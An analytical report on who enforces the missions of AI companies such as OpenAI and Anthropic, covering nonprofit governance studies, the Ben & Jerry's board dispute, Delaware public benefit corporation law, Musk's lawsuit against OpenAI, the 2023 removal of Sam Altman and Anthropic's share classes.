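A later study, Fisman and Hubbard's *Precautionary savings and the governance of nonprofit organizations*, found that in states with poor oversight, managers' pay followed donations more closely and charities saved a smaller share of what donors gave. Managers seem to take more for themselves when oversight is weak. But Core, Guay and Verdi's *Agency problems of excess endowment holdings in not-for-profit firms* (2004) points out that the extra pay could be a reward for raising money, which boards use as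 a substitute for outside supervision.

Core and colleagues looked at hoarding instead. They predicted how much each nonprofit should hold in savings, based on factors such as its size and how much its revenue fluctuated, and counted anything above that as excess. The quarter of nonprofits with the largest excess paid their chief executives about 6% more than the rest and devoted 1.66 percentage points less of their spending to charitable programmes. The final version, *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* (2006), tested whether these nonprofits were saving for growth. Most kept their excess for years, and their programmes didn't grow any faster.

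These effects are modest. Another study, *Do operating reserves stabilize spending by nonprofit organizations?*, covers 1995 to 2011 and finds no link between reserves and this kind of mismanagement.

### Specific rules and general powers

*Constraining Managers without Owners* (Desai and Yetman, 2004) is the most useful of the charity studies for anyone drafting a mission. It uses about 52,000 annual records from charities and 38,000 from private foundations, and divides state law into three parts. The first stops insiders from taking a charity's assets, for example by requiring notice to the attorney general before a charity sells substantially all of them. The second requires charities to register and file documents such as audited accounts. The third covers general enforcement, including whether anyone besides the attorney general can sue.

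They then estimated what happens when a state moves from the bottom quarter of the ranking to the top quarter:

| Outcome | Stricter rules on assets | Stricter reporting | Stronger general enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of a charity's spending that goes to programmes | About 1% higher | About 1% higher | No separate effect |
| Chance that a charity spends at least as much on fundraising as it raises | About 14% lower | About 12% lower | No separate effect |
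| Foundations' payouts, relative to the legal minimum | About 7% higher | About 4% higher | No separate effect |

Desai and Yetman also checked whether charities spent more when people needed them more. Charities generally did the opposite, spending more when the local economy did well and less when it did badly. This pattern was weaker in states with stricter rules. Of all their results, this comes closest to showing that rules help a charity fulfil its mission rather than keep its costs down.

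Specific duties appear to work better than general authority, but I would not lean on the contrast too heavily.

The enforcement index has only three items, and one, a court's power to change a charity's purpose when the original becomes obsolete, has little to do with catching misconduct. The statistics also treat each charity as separate evidence about its state's laws, although there are only about fifty sets of laws to compare. That probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

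Some of the improvement from stricter reporting may be in the reports themselves. The University of Texas at Austin's *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* notes that many nonprofit managers overstate the share of spending that goes to programmes. Most of these studies rely on that figure.

Donors can write specific rules too. Fisman and Hubbard describe a donor who gave storm windows to his daughter's school because he was sure that nobody could use the gift for something else. In *Donor Governance and Financial Management in Prominent US Art Museums*, Yermack found that museums whose donors placed strong restrictions on their gifts spent less on administration and more on programmes. They also saved 45 cents of each extra dollar donated, so managers with a large endowment may be obeying donors rather than hoarding.

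Yermack's study comes close to testing the effect of wording, because a restricted gift replaces a museum's broad purpose with a narrow one. But a restriction also gives the donor a reason to check how the museum uses the gift, and careful donors may choose well-run museums in the first place.

### Companies that promise to serve everyone

In August 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobby group, that committed them to serve workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the companies who had approved signing it. Of the 48 that answered, only one said its board had. A board would normally vote on a real change of purpose, so the companies presumably didn't expect the statement to change theirs.

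Bebchuk and Tallarita attribute this to directors' incentives. Investors appoint directors, whose pay often depends on the share price. The statement also gave workers and communities no vote and no right to sue. More precise wording would not have changed any of that, so this example is mainly evidence about weak enforcement.

Claudine Gartenberg, Andrea Prat and George Serafeim reached a more encouraging result in 2019, using about 500,000 survey responses from employees of US companies. A strong sense of purpose was not associated with better financial performance by itself, but it was where employees also said that management was clear about its direction and expectations. The link appeared in the responses of middle managers and professional staff rather than those of senior executives.

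A broad purpose can be good for a company if managers make it clear in daily work, much as Chun and Rainey's results suggest for agencies. But the outcome measured here is financial, and a company could have a clear purpose and excellent returns while harming the people it says it serves.

Public benefit corporations should be a closer comparison, but there is little court evidence about them. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, whom Fried and Reiter quote, wrote in 2022 that no case law specifically addressed such corporations, while thousands of cases addressed ordinary companies. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon doubted in 2021 that this legal form would shift directors away from maximising shareholder value.

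### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for social causes as well as profit. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with an independent board, an arrangement that Fried and Reiter believe was the first of its kind.

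Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran finance and operations. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's "historical social mission" and the integrity of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever filled two of the 11 seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed.

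This mission was more specific than an AI company's. The governing documents listed 11 priorities, including sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to a growth hormone for cows. The mission could evolve, but only in ways consistent with its history. The company's articles called the mission "progressive" and "nonpartisan", but also said it sought to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities".

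For two decades, the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the board, it stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008.

A dispute about Israel ended this peace. Since the late 1980s, the businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's there under licence, including in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to stop sales in those territories, and Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the issue.

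On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022, because sales in the territories were inconsistent with its values. It added that it would stay in Israel through "a different arrangement". The chief executive had insisted on that line against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement didn't reflect its position. Israeli law forbids sellers to discriminate by location, so the company may not have been able to stop selling in the territories while staying in Israel.

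At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, senators complained, and Zinger, the licensee, sued. In June 2022, Unilever settled with him by transferring the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, under Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors had wanted to end those sales, but their decision led to Zinger owning the rights he had previously licensed.

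The board sued Unilever over the transfer. They settled in December 2022, with Unilever promising $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. An arbitrator found in March 2024 that Unilever had reasonably refused her first choices, and the board sued again that November.

Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, at the end of 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that removed Mittal and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes, and their case was still open in May 2026.

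Fried and Reiter argue that the 2021 decision went beyond the mission, since none of the 11 priorities concerned the conflict and taking a side in it was not nonpartisan. Their reading is reasonable, but the directors could point to the sentence about injustice in international communities. A precise list does little to limit discretion if a broad sentence beside it can justify almost anything. Enforcement was also weak, because for more than four years everyone involved acted as if Unilever couldn't remove the directors.

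### Too much as well as too little

Fried and Reiter warn that mission guardians can do too much as well as too little, and their main example is Ben & Jerry's. They use the term "double trouble" for cases where guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They see this both at Ben & Jerry's and in the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss its chief executive in 2023.

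The evidence for this is thin. The paper identifies only three companies that have ever had such guardians, and the third, Anthropic, hasn't had a comparable crisis. Fried discloses having worked as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers. That is a reason to check the paper's interpretations against the directors' side, though it doesn't make the account wrong. The account rests largely on court filings and press reports.

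The damage to Unilever is hard to measure, too. Its shares lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the announcement, but Unilever had also just published disappointing results and warned about rising costs. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but a longer period includes more causes other than the announcement.

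Whether the guardians defeated their own mission depends on which part of it you consider. They failed completely on sales in Israel. But they had worked with Unilever for twenty years without an open break, and in 2023 they got it to agree to pay $2 million a year for Palestinian almonds for at least ten years. Their limited power also contributed a lot to their failure in Israel, since Unilever could dispose of the Israeli business without them. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the directors may have misunderstood those limits, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

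The case shows that guardians can do too much, but it is weak evidence of how often they will. It also doesn't show how anyone would recognise the right amount. Fried and Reiter admit they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians, and it is hard to see how they could know when the mission can't be measured.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Two large companies have had mission-led owners without this kind of conflict. A charitable trust holds roughly 80% of the votes in the Hershey Company, the chocolate maker, and uses its income to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. The people who run each controlling body choose their own successors, as happened at Ben & Jerry's.

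However, Hershey's trustees and the Novo Nordisk Foundation both need their companies to make money. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep the school funded, and would breach it by appointing directors who put other goals ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation aims to give its company a stable basis and to fund medical research, hospital work on diabetes, and "scientific, humanitarian and social purposes". Investors also want those profits, which anyone can see in the companies' accounts.

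That last purpose is about as vague as benefiting humanity, yet it causes investors little trouble because it governs how the foundation spends its dividends. OpenAI's and Anthropic's missions govern how the company itself behaves, including whether it sells a profitable product. This comparison suggests that vague wording matters most when following the mission would cost investors money.

Even at Hershey, the interests don't match perfectly. Fried and Reiter cite research by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, who found that the trust's control imposed some costs. Companies such as Bosch and Patagonia avoid the conflict more simply by having mission-led control and no outside investors.

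### What carries over to AI companies

None of this research compares organisations that have the same overseers and differ only in how their missions are worded. Chun and Rainey come closest to isolating the effect of wording, because all their agencies belong to one government, but Congress watches some agencies far more closely than others. Desai and Yetman better isolate the effect of oversight, because charities with similar missions operate under different state laws.

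The charity findings apply best to money, such as executives' pay or a foundation's spending, and less well to safety. An AI company could pay its directors modestly, file every report on time and still release a dangerous model, which none of the measures in these studies would detect. Most charities also don't have employees who stand to become rich if the organisation grows.

Competition is another difference. If a museum's managers misspend a gift, no rival museum gains much. But Fried and Reiter expect that if an AI company's guardians turn down a profitable but risky project, companies without guardians will quickly pursue it. So guardians at one or two companies may do little for society even when they judge every case correctly, and clearer wording in their charters wouldn't help.

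## Who can take an AI company to court for failing its mission?

Someone with good evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has abandoned its mission usually can't sue the company for doing so. A person needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court, and American law gives very few people standing to enforce an organisation's mission. Someone injured by a product can sue over the injury, but that claim doesn't depend on the mission.

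Charity law governs OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) governs both OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic.

### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

Directors of a charity owe their duties to its purpose, and courts can enforce those duties strictly. The 2025 letter Not for Private Gain argued that even approval by directors with no personal stake can't protect a deal that clearly threatens that purpose.

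The state's attorney general enforces those duties. In California, nobody else could until 1964, when the state's supreme court let a college's trustees sue in *Holt*. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, recounts this history. The *Holt* judges saw practical problems in leaving all enforcement to the attorney general. They also wanted to protect charities from harassment by the general public, but saw less risk of that from trustees, who are few and already responsible for running the charity.

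Donors have gained standing more slowly. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue over a chair in cardiothoracic surgery at UCLA. Under the donor's terms, the money would go to another University of California medical school if UCLA didn't meet certain conditions. UCLA took the money but failed to hire anyone qualified. The 1959 version of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of trust law that judges often follow, denied standing to people who had merely created a charitable trust, but the 2012 version grants it.

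A private person can also ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, as a "relator". OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) notes that the California attorney general's office refused Musk's request to do so.

Everyone else has to persuade the attorney general to act. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. They could submit arguments and evidence, but they could not compel the office to act.

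### How courts read a broad purpose

A charity can legally have a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity. The Restatement has no fixed standard for what benefits a community, because communities' interests change over time. A charitable trust also doesn't have to name a specific purpose.

Broad mission language makes it harder for donors to sue, though. A donor creates a charitable trust only by giving property for a charitable purpose and intending to bind the recipient to it. A gift to a hospital for its general purposes creates no trust for the donor to enforce, but a gift for medical research does, even though the hospital already does research. Someone who gives money to an AI nonprofit simply because they like its mission is much like the hospital's general donor, and may have no trust to enforce.

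The attorney general doesn't need to point to a special gift, because the certificate of incorporation already binds the nonprofit. But charity law works much better against people who take assets than against boards that judge badly. OpenAI's letter argues that three California cases cited by its critics bear little resemblance to its own conduct. In one, telemarketers collected donations under false pretences. In the other two, nonprofits allegedly handed assets to their own members. That argument has some merit, because none of the cases required a court to decide whether a risky product was good for humanity.

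### What the directors of a PBC owe

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to name one or more "specific public benefits" in its certificate of incorporation. It defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on one or more categories of people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The law doesn't define "specific", and nothing in the text clearly rules out a benefit as broad as helping all of humanity.

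Section 365 contains the directors' balancing duty, but it also gives them strong protection. They satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if a balancing decision meets three conditions:

- The directors informed themselves before deciding.
- They had no disqualifying personal interest in the outcome.
- The decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

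In the earlier example, a company chooses between releasing a powerful model now, waiting six months and never releasing it. A court would probably accept any of the three choices if the directors had read the test results and had no conflict of interest. It would examine how the board decided, and would reject the choice itself only if it was close to absurd.

Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions. A director whose fortune depends on the share price can therefore vote to release a model and still count as disinterested, unless the same holding would create a conflict at an ordinary company.

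The mission gives no rights to the people it is supposed to help. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. If Anthropic's directors neglected "the long term benefit of humanity", no one could sue them for breaching a duty owed to them as a beneficiary.

Even a stockholder who won might not collect any money from the directors. Delaware companies can free their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. Unless a director has a conflict of interest, failing to balance competing interests doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose. A company can change that default in its certificate, which would be a fairly easy way for an AI company to show that it meant its promise.

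### The report that stockholders receive

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must set out the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board has adopted for measuring progress, "objective factual information" based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

The board picks both the objectives and the standards used in the statement. An AI company could measure humanity's benefit by the number of people who use its chatbot, and then truthfully report great success. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or use anyone else's standard unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

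The rule does have the advantage that, on the face of the text, a stockholder with only a few shares could sue if the company never sent the statement, and that failure would be easy to prove. The ownership threshold for lawsuits, described next, covers only claims about balancing.

### What listing on a stock exchange changes

Only stockholders can sue over balancing, and section 367 requires them to own a combined total of at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

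| Value of the company | Stake needed if it is unlisted | Stake needed if it is listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million |
| $1.75 trillion | $35 billion | $2 million |

Listing on a stock exchange doesn't change the stake shareholders need to sue a small company, but for a company worth $1.75 trillion, it divides that stake by 17,500, to about one share in every 875,000.

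Before a large AI company goes public, hardly anyone can meet the 2% ownership threshold for suing. According to *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026), the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI's for-profit arm, Microsoft holds 27%, and employees and other investors hold 47%. The foundation has little need to sue because it can replace the directors. Microsoft has billions of dollars at stake in OpenAI's commercial success. Few of the other investors could assemble a 2% stake without help.

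Once a company is listed, a pension fund, an early employee or a campaign group with one rich supporter could hold enough stock to sue. Not for Private Gain objected in 2025 that the stockholders who can sue a PBC have strong financial reasons to push it towards profit. That is a good objection to the rule for unlisted companies, but a weaker one for listed companies, where someone could buy $2 million of stock purely to defend the mission. But a hedge fund could just as easily buy the same stake and sue because the company was sacrificing too much profit, since stockholders' returns are one of the interests directors must balance.

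Delaware has also closed one possible way around the threshold. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied the threshold to derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. The current version applies it to any action to enforce the balancing duty.

To bring a derivative suit, a stockholder who meets the threshold must generally also have owned shares when the board made the decision, so she can't buy shares after learning of a reckless release and then sue over it. She must also ask the board to bring the case itself, or show why asking would be pointless. Then she has to prove that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that their decision was beyond the bounds of sound judgment, even though the company holds most of the evidence.

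No one can predict with much confidence how a judge would handle a balancing claim against an AI company, because the court would have little or no precedent to follow. Wilson Sonsini lawyers found no case law on PBCs in 2022, almost a decade after Delaware created the form.

### Musk's gifts to OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit relied on charity law, and it got as far as a jury.

Musk and Sam Altman were OpenAI's first co-chairs. Between 2016 and 2020 Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in the early years and $12.7 million for office rent. By 2017 the founders had come to think donations would never pay for building AGI. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever seemed to favour adding a for-profit affiliate, while Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla.

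That September, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to stay, and that otherwise he was a "fool" paying for their start-up. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman gave similar assurances, but in private notes from November 2017 he wrote that if they became a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a social purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie".

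Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying the rent until September 2020. In March 2019 OpenAI announced its capped-profit subsidiary. It moved all its employees and substantially all the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed to the subsidiary. Altman had sent Musk a summary of the terms in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement just before it went out, but Musk didn't reply to either.

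Elon Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024. His main claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. He also alleged fraud and unjust enrichment (that the defendants had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense), and he accused Microsoft of knowingly helping. The court postponed his antitrust claims and several others to a second phase.

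### Was there a trust?

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring until the trial. Courthouse News reported that she had emails between the founders but no gift document with terms and conditions. She thought the emails were some evidence that Musk had given the money subject to commitments, but not enough to justify an injunction. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as calling whether a trust existed "a toss-up".

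She still took the complaint seriously. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) reports that she thought using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes irreparable harm. She added that if Musk's gifts had created a trust, the balance of fairness would "certainly" favour him. Without a trust, according to Fortune (2025), he would have had no standing. His case, despite its great public importance, therefore depended on what a few people had meant in emails almost ten years earlier.

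OpenAI then asked her to end the case without a trial, and in January 2026 she refused that too. Her ruling settled several points in Musk's favour:

- A donor who creates a charitable trust can sue to enforce it. OpenAI had argued that California never adopted this part of the newer Restatement.
- Musk kept his standing although he had given most of the money through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. These are accounts whose sponsor legally owns the money and usually follows the donor's advice about where to send it.
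- California law could apply although OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, because its main office, activities and charitable assets are in California.
- A donor's conditions can match what the charity already does. Musk didn't have to ask for something outside OpenAI's mission.

She left it to a jury to decide whether Musk had attached those conditions and whether he had sued in time. She ruled only that a reasonable jury could agree with him.

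### The trial and the verdict

The trial in Oakland took three weeks. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) lists Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the witnesses. Musk told the jury that the case was simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity".

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and sued only after starting a rival company, xAI. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the defence also argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a trust, and stressed that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion.

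The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI never decided whether the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the nine jurors stopped at the first question on the form, which was about timing. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, they unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

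Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, counted from when he discovered the breach or should have. He filed in August 2024, so the claim was late if he knew or should have known by August 2021. Musk said that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he understood the full extent only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed to the for-profit subsidiary it had announced in 2019. The jury could also have read Musk's September 2020 comment that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which is hard to reconcile with his account of finding out in 2023.

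OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the finding substantive, because in his view Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Musk called it a "calendar technicality". Deadlines for suing serve a purpose, since by 2024 thousands of people had joined or invested in OpenAI and witnesses' memories had faded. But the finding did not settle whether OpenAI kept its promises, because no one decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke the terms of any such trust, or whether Altman and Brockman unfairly enriched themselves.

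Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reports that in late May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on the antitrust claims. The appeal will be difficult, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge said there was so much evidence for this finding that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot". Murray and Andhov expect the appeal to turn on a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person would have realised that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk wins the appeal, he would probably need another trial to settle whether OpenAI failed its mission.

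### Who has both the power and the motive?

Tallarita doubted in 2024 that anyone outside an AI company could hold its board to a social mission. An enforcer would need good reasons to act, a financial incentive and real power, and he couldn't find anyone with all three. A donor could write a contract that bans particular deals, such as selling assets to for-profit firms or giving executives stock options, but no contract can specify which chief executive to hire or when to fire her. He wants AI companies to give outsiders the power to enforce the mission and strong incentives to use it, though he concedes the problem may have no solution.

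Musk came closer to being the ideal plaintiff than almost anyone could. The judge had accepted that he had standing to sue, he was the world's richest person, and he badly wanted to win. But his motive was also OpenAI's best argument against him, because a rival gains from any outcome that damages the company, whether or not humanity benefits. Musk did ask for the $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust rather than to him.

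Musk's lawsuit also produced evidence, which no attorney general had published, about matters outsiders had been guessing at for years. It included Brockman's notes and a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans.

The alternative is to leave enforcement entirely to the attorney general, who answers to the public and has no competing AI business. One office can also negotiate, while donors suing separately might demand incompatible things. Negotiation has had some effect at OpenAI. In its 2025 letter, the company listed discussions with the California and Delaware offices among the things that preceded its decision that May to keep the nonprofit in control. The two offices attached further conditions when they let the restructuring go ahead that October.

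However, this argument supports giving the attorney general the leading role more than it supports excluding everyone else. If only the attorney general can sue, a good case may never be brought, because nobody can force a busy office to bring it. Letting donors sue would reduce that risk, and judges could dismiss their bad lawsuits. The *Holt* court saw no rule or policy against supplementing the attorney general's power, and a few serious donors would hardly overload the courts.

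### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI maintains that it never gave anyone a reason to sue. In a 2025 letter, it argues that its mission required more money than donors would ever give. GPT-3, released in 2020, used more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. Many investors turned OpenAI down because of its unusual structure, and others made their money conditional on changing it. OpenAI also argues that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead.

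OpenAI also denies that the nonprofit lost anything improperly. The nonprofit transferred assets to the capped-profit subsidiary in 2019 in return for a stake that an independent valuation put at fair market value. Under the new structure, the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. OpenAI compares itself to Mozilla, the foundation whose for-profit subsidiary makes the Firefox browser.

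A court can examine the 2019 valuation, and anyone can look up who appoints the directors. A fair price would rebut much of the accusation that insiders took charitable assets. It wouldn't settle whether a charity should have sold control over potentially dangerous technology at any price, though OpenAI says the nonprofit kept that control.

The argument about competition is much harder to test, and it would justify almost anything. If humanity is better off with OpenAI leading the field, then every investment, partnership and product launch that keeps it in the lead serves the mission. The premise may be true, but a judge cannot check it, and OpenAI could have used the same reasoning to defend any structure it chose.

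### What clearer wording would have changed

Better drafting would have removed some of these obstacles and left others exactly where they were.

| Obstacle | Would clearer wording help? |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody could show on what terms Musk gave the money. | Yes. A signed page with his two conditions would have settled whether they existed. |
| A board can present almost any decision as good for humanity. | Yes, if the wording rules out particular actions. |
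| The public has no standing. | No. A precise promise to someone who can't sue is still unenforceable by that person. |
| Stockholders in an unlisted PBC need a 2% stake. | No, as long as their claim is about balancing. |
| Musk sued too late. | Partly. |
| Attorneys general have too few staff. | No, though a clear breach takes less work to prove. |

Vague promises also make it harder to tell when to sue. An organisation can drift away from a vague promise for years without plainly breaking it on any particular day, which is roughly what Musk said had happened to him. If the promise had been a written one never to create a for-profit subsidiary, everyone would have known that it was broken on 11 March 2019. That could have prompted Musk to sue while he still had time, but it would also have made a lawsuit in 2024 even more hopeless.

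Precise wording might help a PBC's stockholders in a way the table leaves out. If a certificate flatly prohibited releasing a model that had failed a named test, a stockholder could argue that the directors had violated the certificate and had no discretion to balance competing interests. The ownership threshold and the protection for informed, disinterested decisions both apply to balancing, so they arguably wouldn't apply to her claim.

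## Who inside OpenAI and Anthropic decides what the mission requires?

Judges rarely get to decide what an AI company's mission requires, so the decision falls to people inside the company, formally the board of directors. But when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the company's staff and its largest investor got him reinstated within days.

### The removal of Sam Altman

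OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors at the time: Altman, his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The nonprofit controlled the whole group and had no shareholders. Four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman.

The directors told the public very little. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), but gave no examples. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes one director's later statement that the aim of firing him was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission".

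The directors were almost certainly entitled to remove Altman. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the decision and concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. WilmerHale also concluded that they had acted because of a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety.

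Three groups then worked to reverse the decision:

- **Staff.** More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.
- **Microsoft.** It promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI and played a central part in the talks over Altman's return. It also supplied the computers. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.
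- **Investors.** Some pulled out of a planned purchase of employees' shares, and some considered valuing their own stakes at zero.

Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Their replacements came mainly from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

Microsoft, the investors and almost all of the staff had no vote on the decision. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates gain real authority by knowing more than their superiors. OpenAI's staff had a simpler source of power in their ability to quit and take most of the company's value with them.

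Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. In October 2025, Sutskever testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He admitted that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked it with others involved. He thought the board had rushed the process and lacked experience.

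Sutskever also described an argument about the mission. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

The wording of the mission supports her answer quite well, outrageous as it sounds. OpenAI's certificate commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, and nothing in that sentence requires OpenAI to survive. The Charter even describes circumstances in which OpenAI would stop competing. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built much the same technology at a company with no such mission, and it's hard to see how humanity would have gained from that. Both sides could sincerely appeal to the mission, and it couldn't settle the argument.

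### Would a more precise mission have helped the board?

OpenAI's directors accused Altman of misleading them, and the mission clause doesn't mention candour. A rule about what the chief executive had to tell the board would have been more useful to them than a clearer definition of humanity's benefit, which would have helped little.

By Helen Toner's account, Sam Altman did not tell OpenAI's board about ChatGPT before its launch on 30 November 2022. If OpenAI's rules had required him to notify the board before any major product launch, he would have broken that rule. The directors could have raised the breach at once, or cited it in a single sentence when they dismissed him a year later. Employees might have thought dismissal too harsh, but they would have known the reason for it.

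A set procedure would also have helped. WilmerHale found that the board acted without a full inquiry, without giving Altman a chance to respond, and without warning the people whose support it needed. If the rules had required an inquiry first, the directors would have had findings to show the staff.

However, the directors could have given examples in 2023 without any such rule, and they chose not to. Better rules also wouldn't have changed what employees stood to lose or where else they could work. So precise wording would have strengthened the board's argument, but it probably wouldn't have changed the outcome.

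Since October 2025, a board committee of OpenAI's nonprofit has been able to halt a model's release. But Stokel-Walker notes that under the company's safety framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has spread control among more groups. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic tells investors that it has a "novel" governance structure with five classes of common stock:

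| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of a board majority | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
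| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' single share gives them control of most stockholder votes, including the election of three of the seven directors. They would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every other stockholder with a general vote opposed them. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute their voting power. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

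The founders' extra votes are a recent addition. Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never had such votes, and that the votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders.

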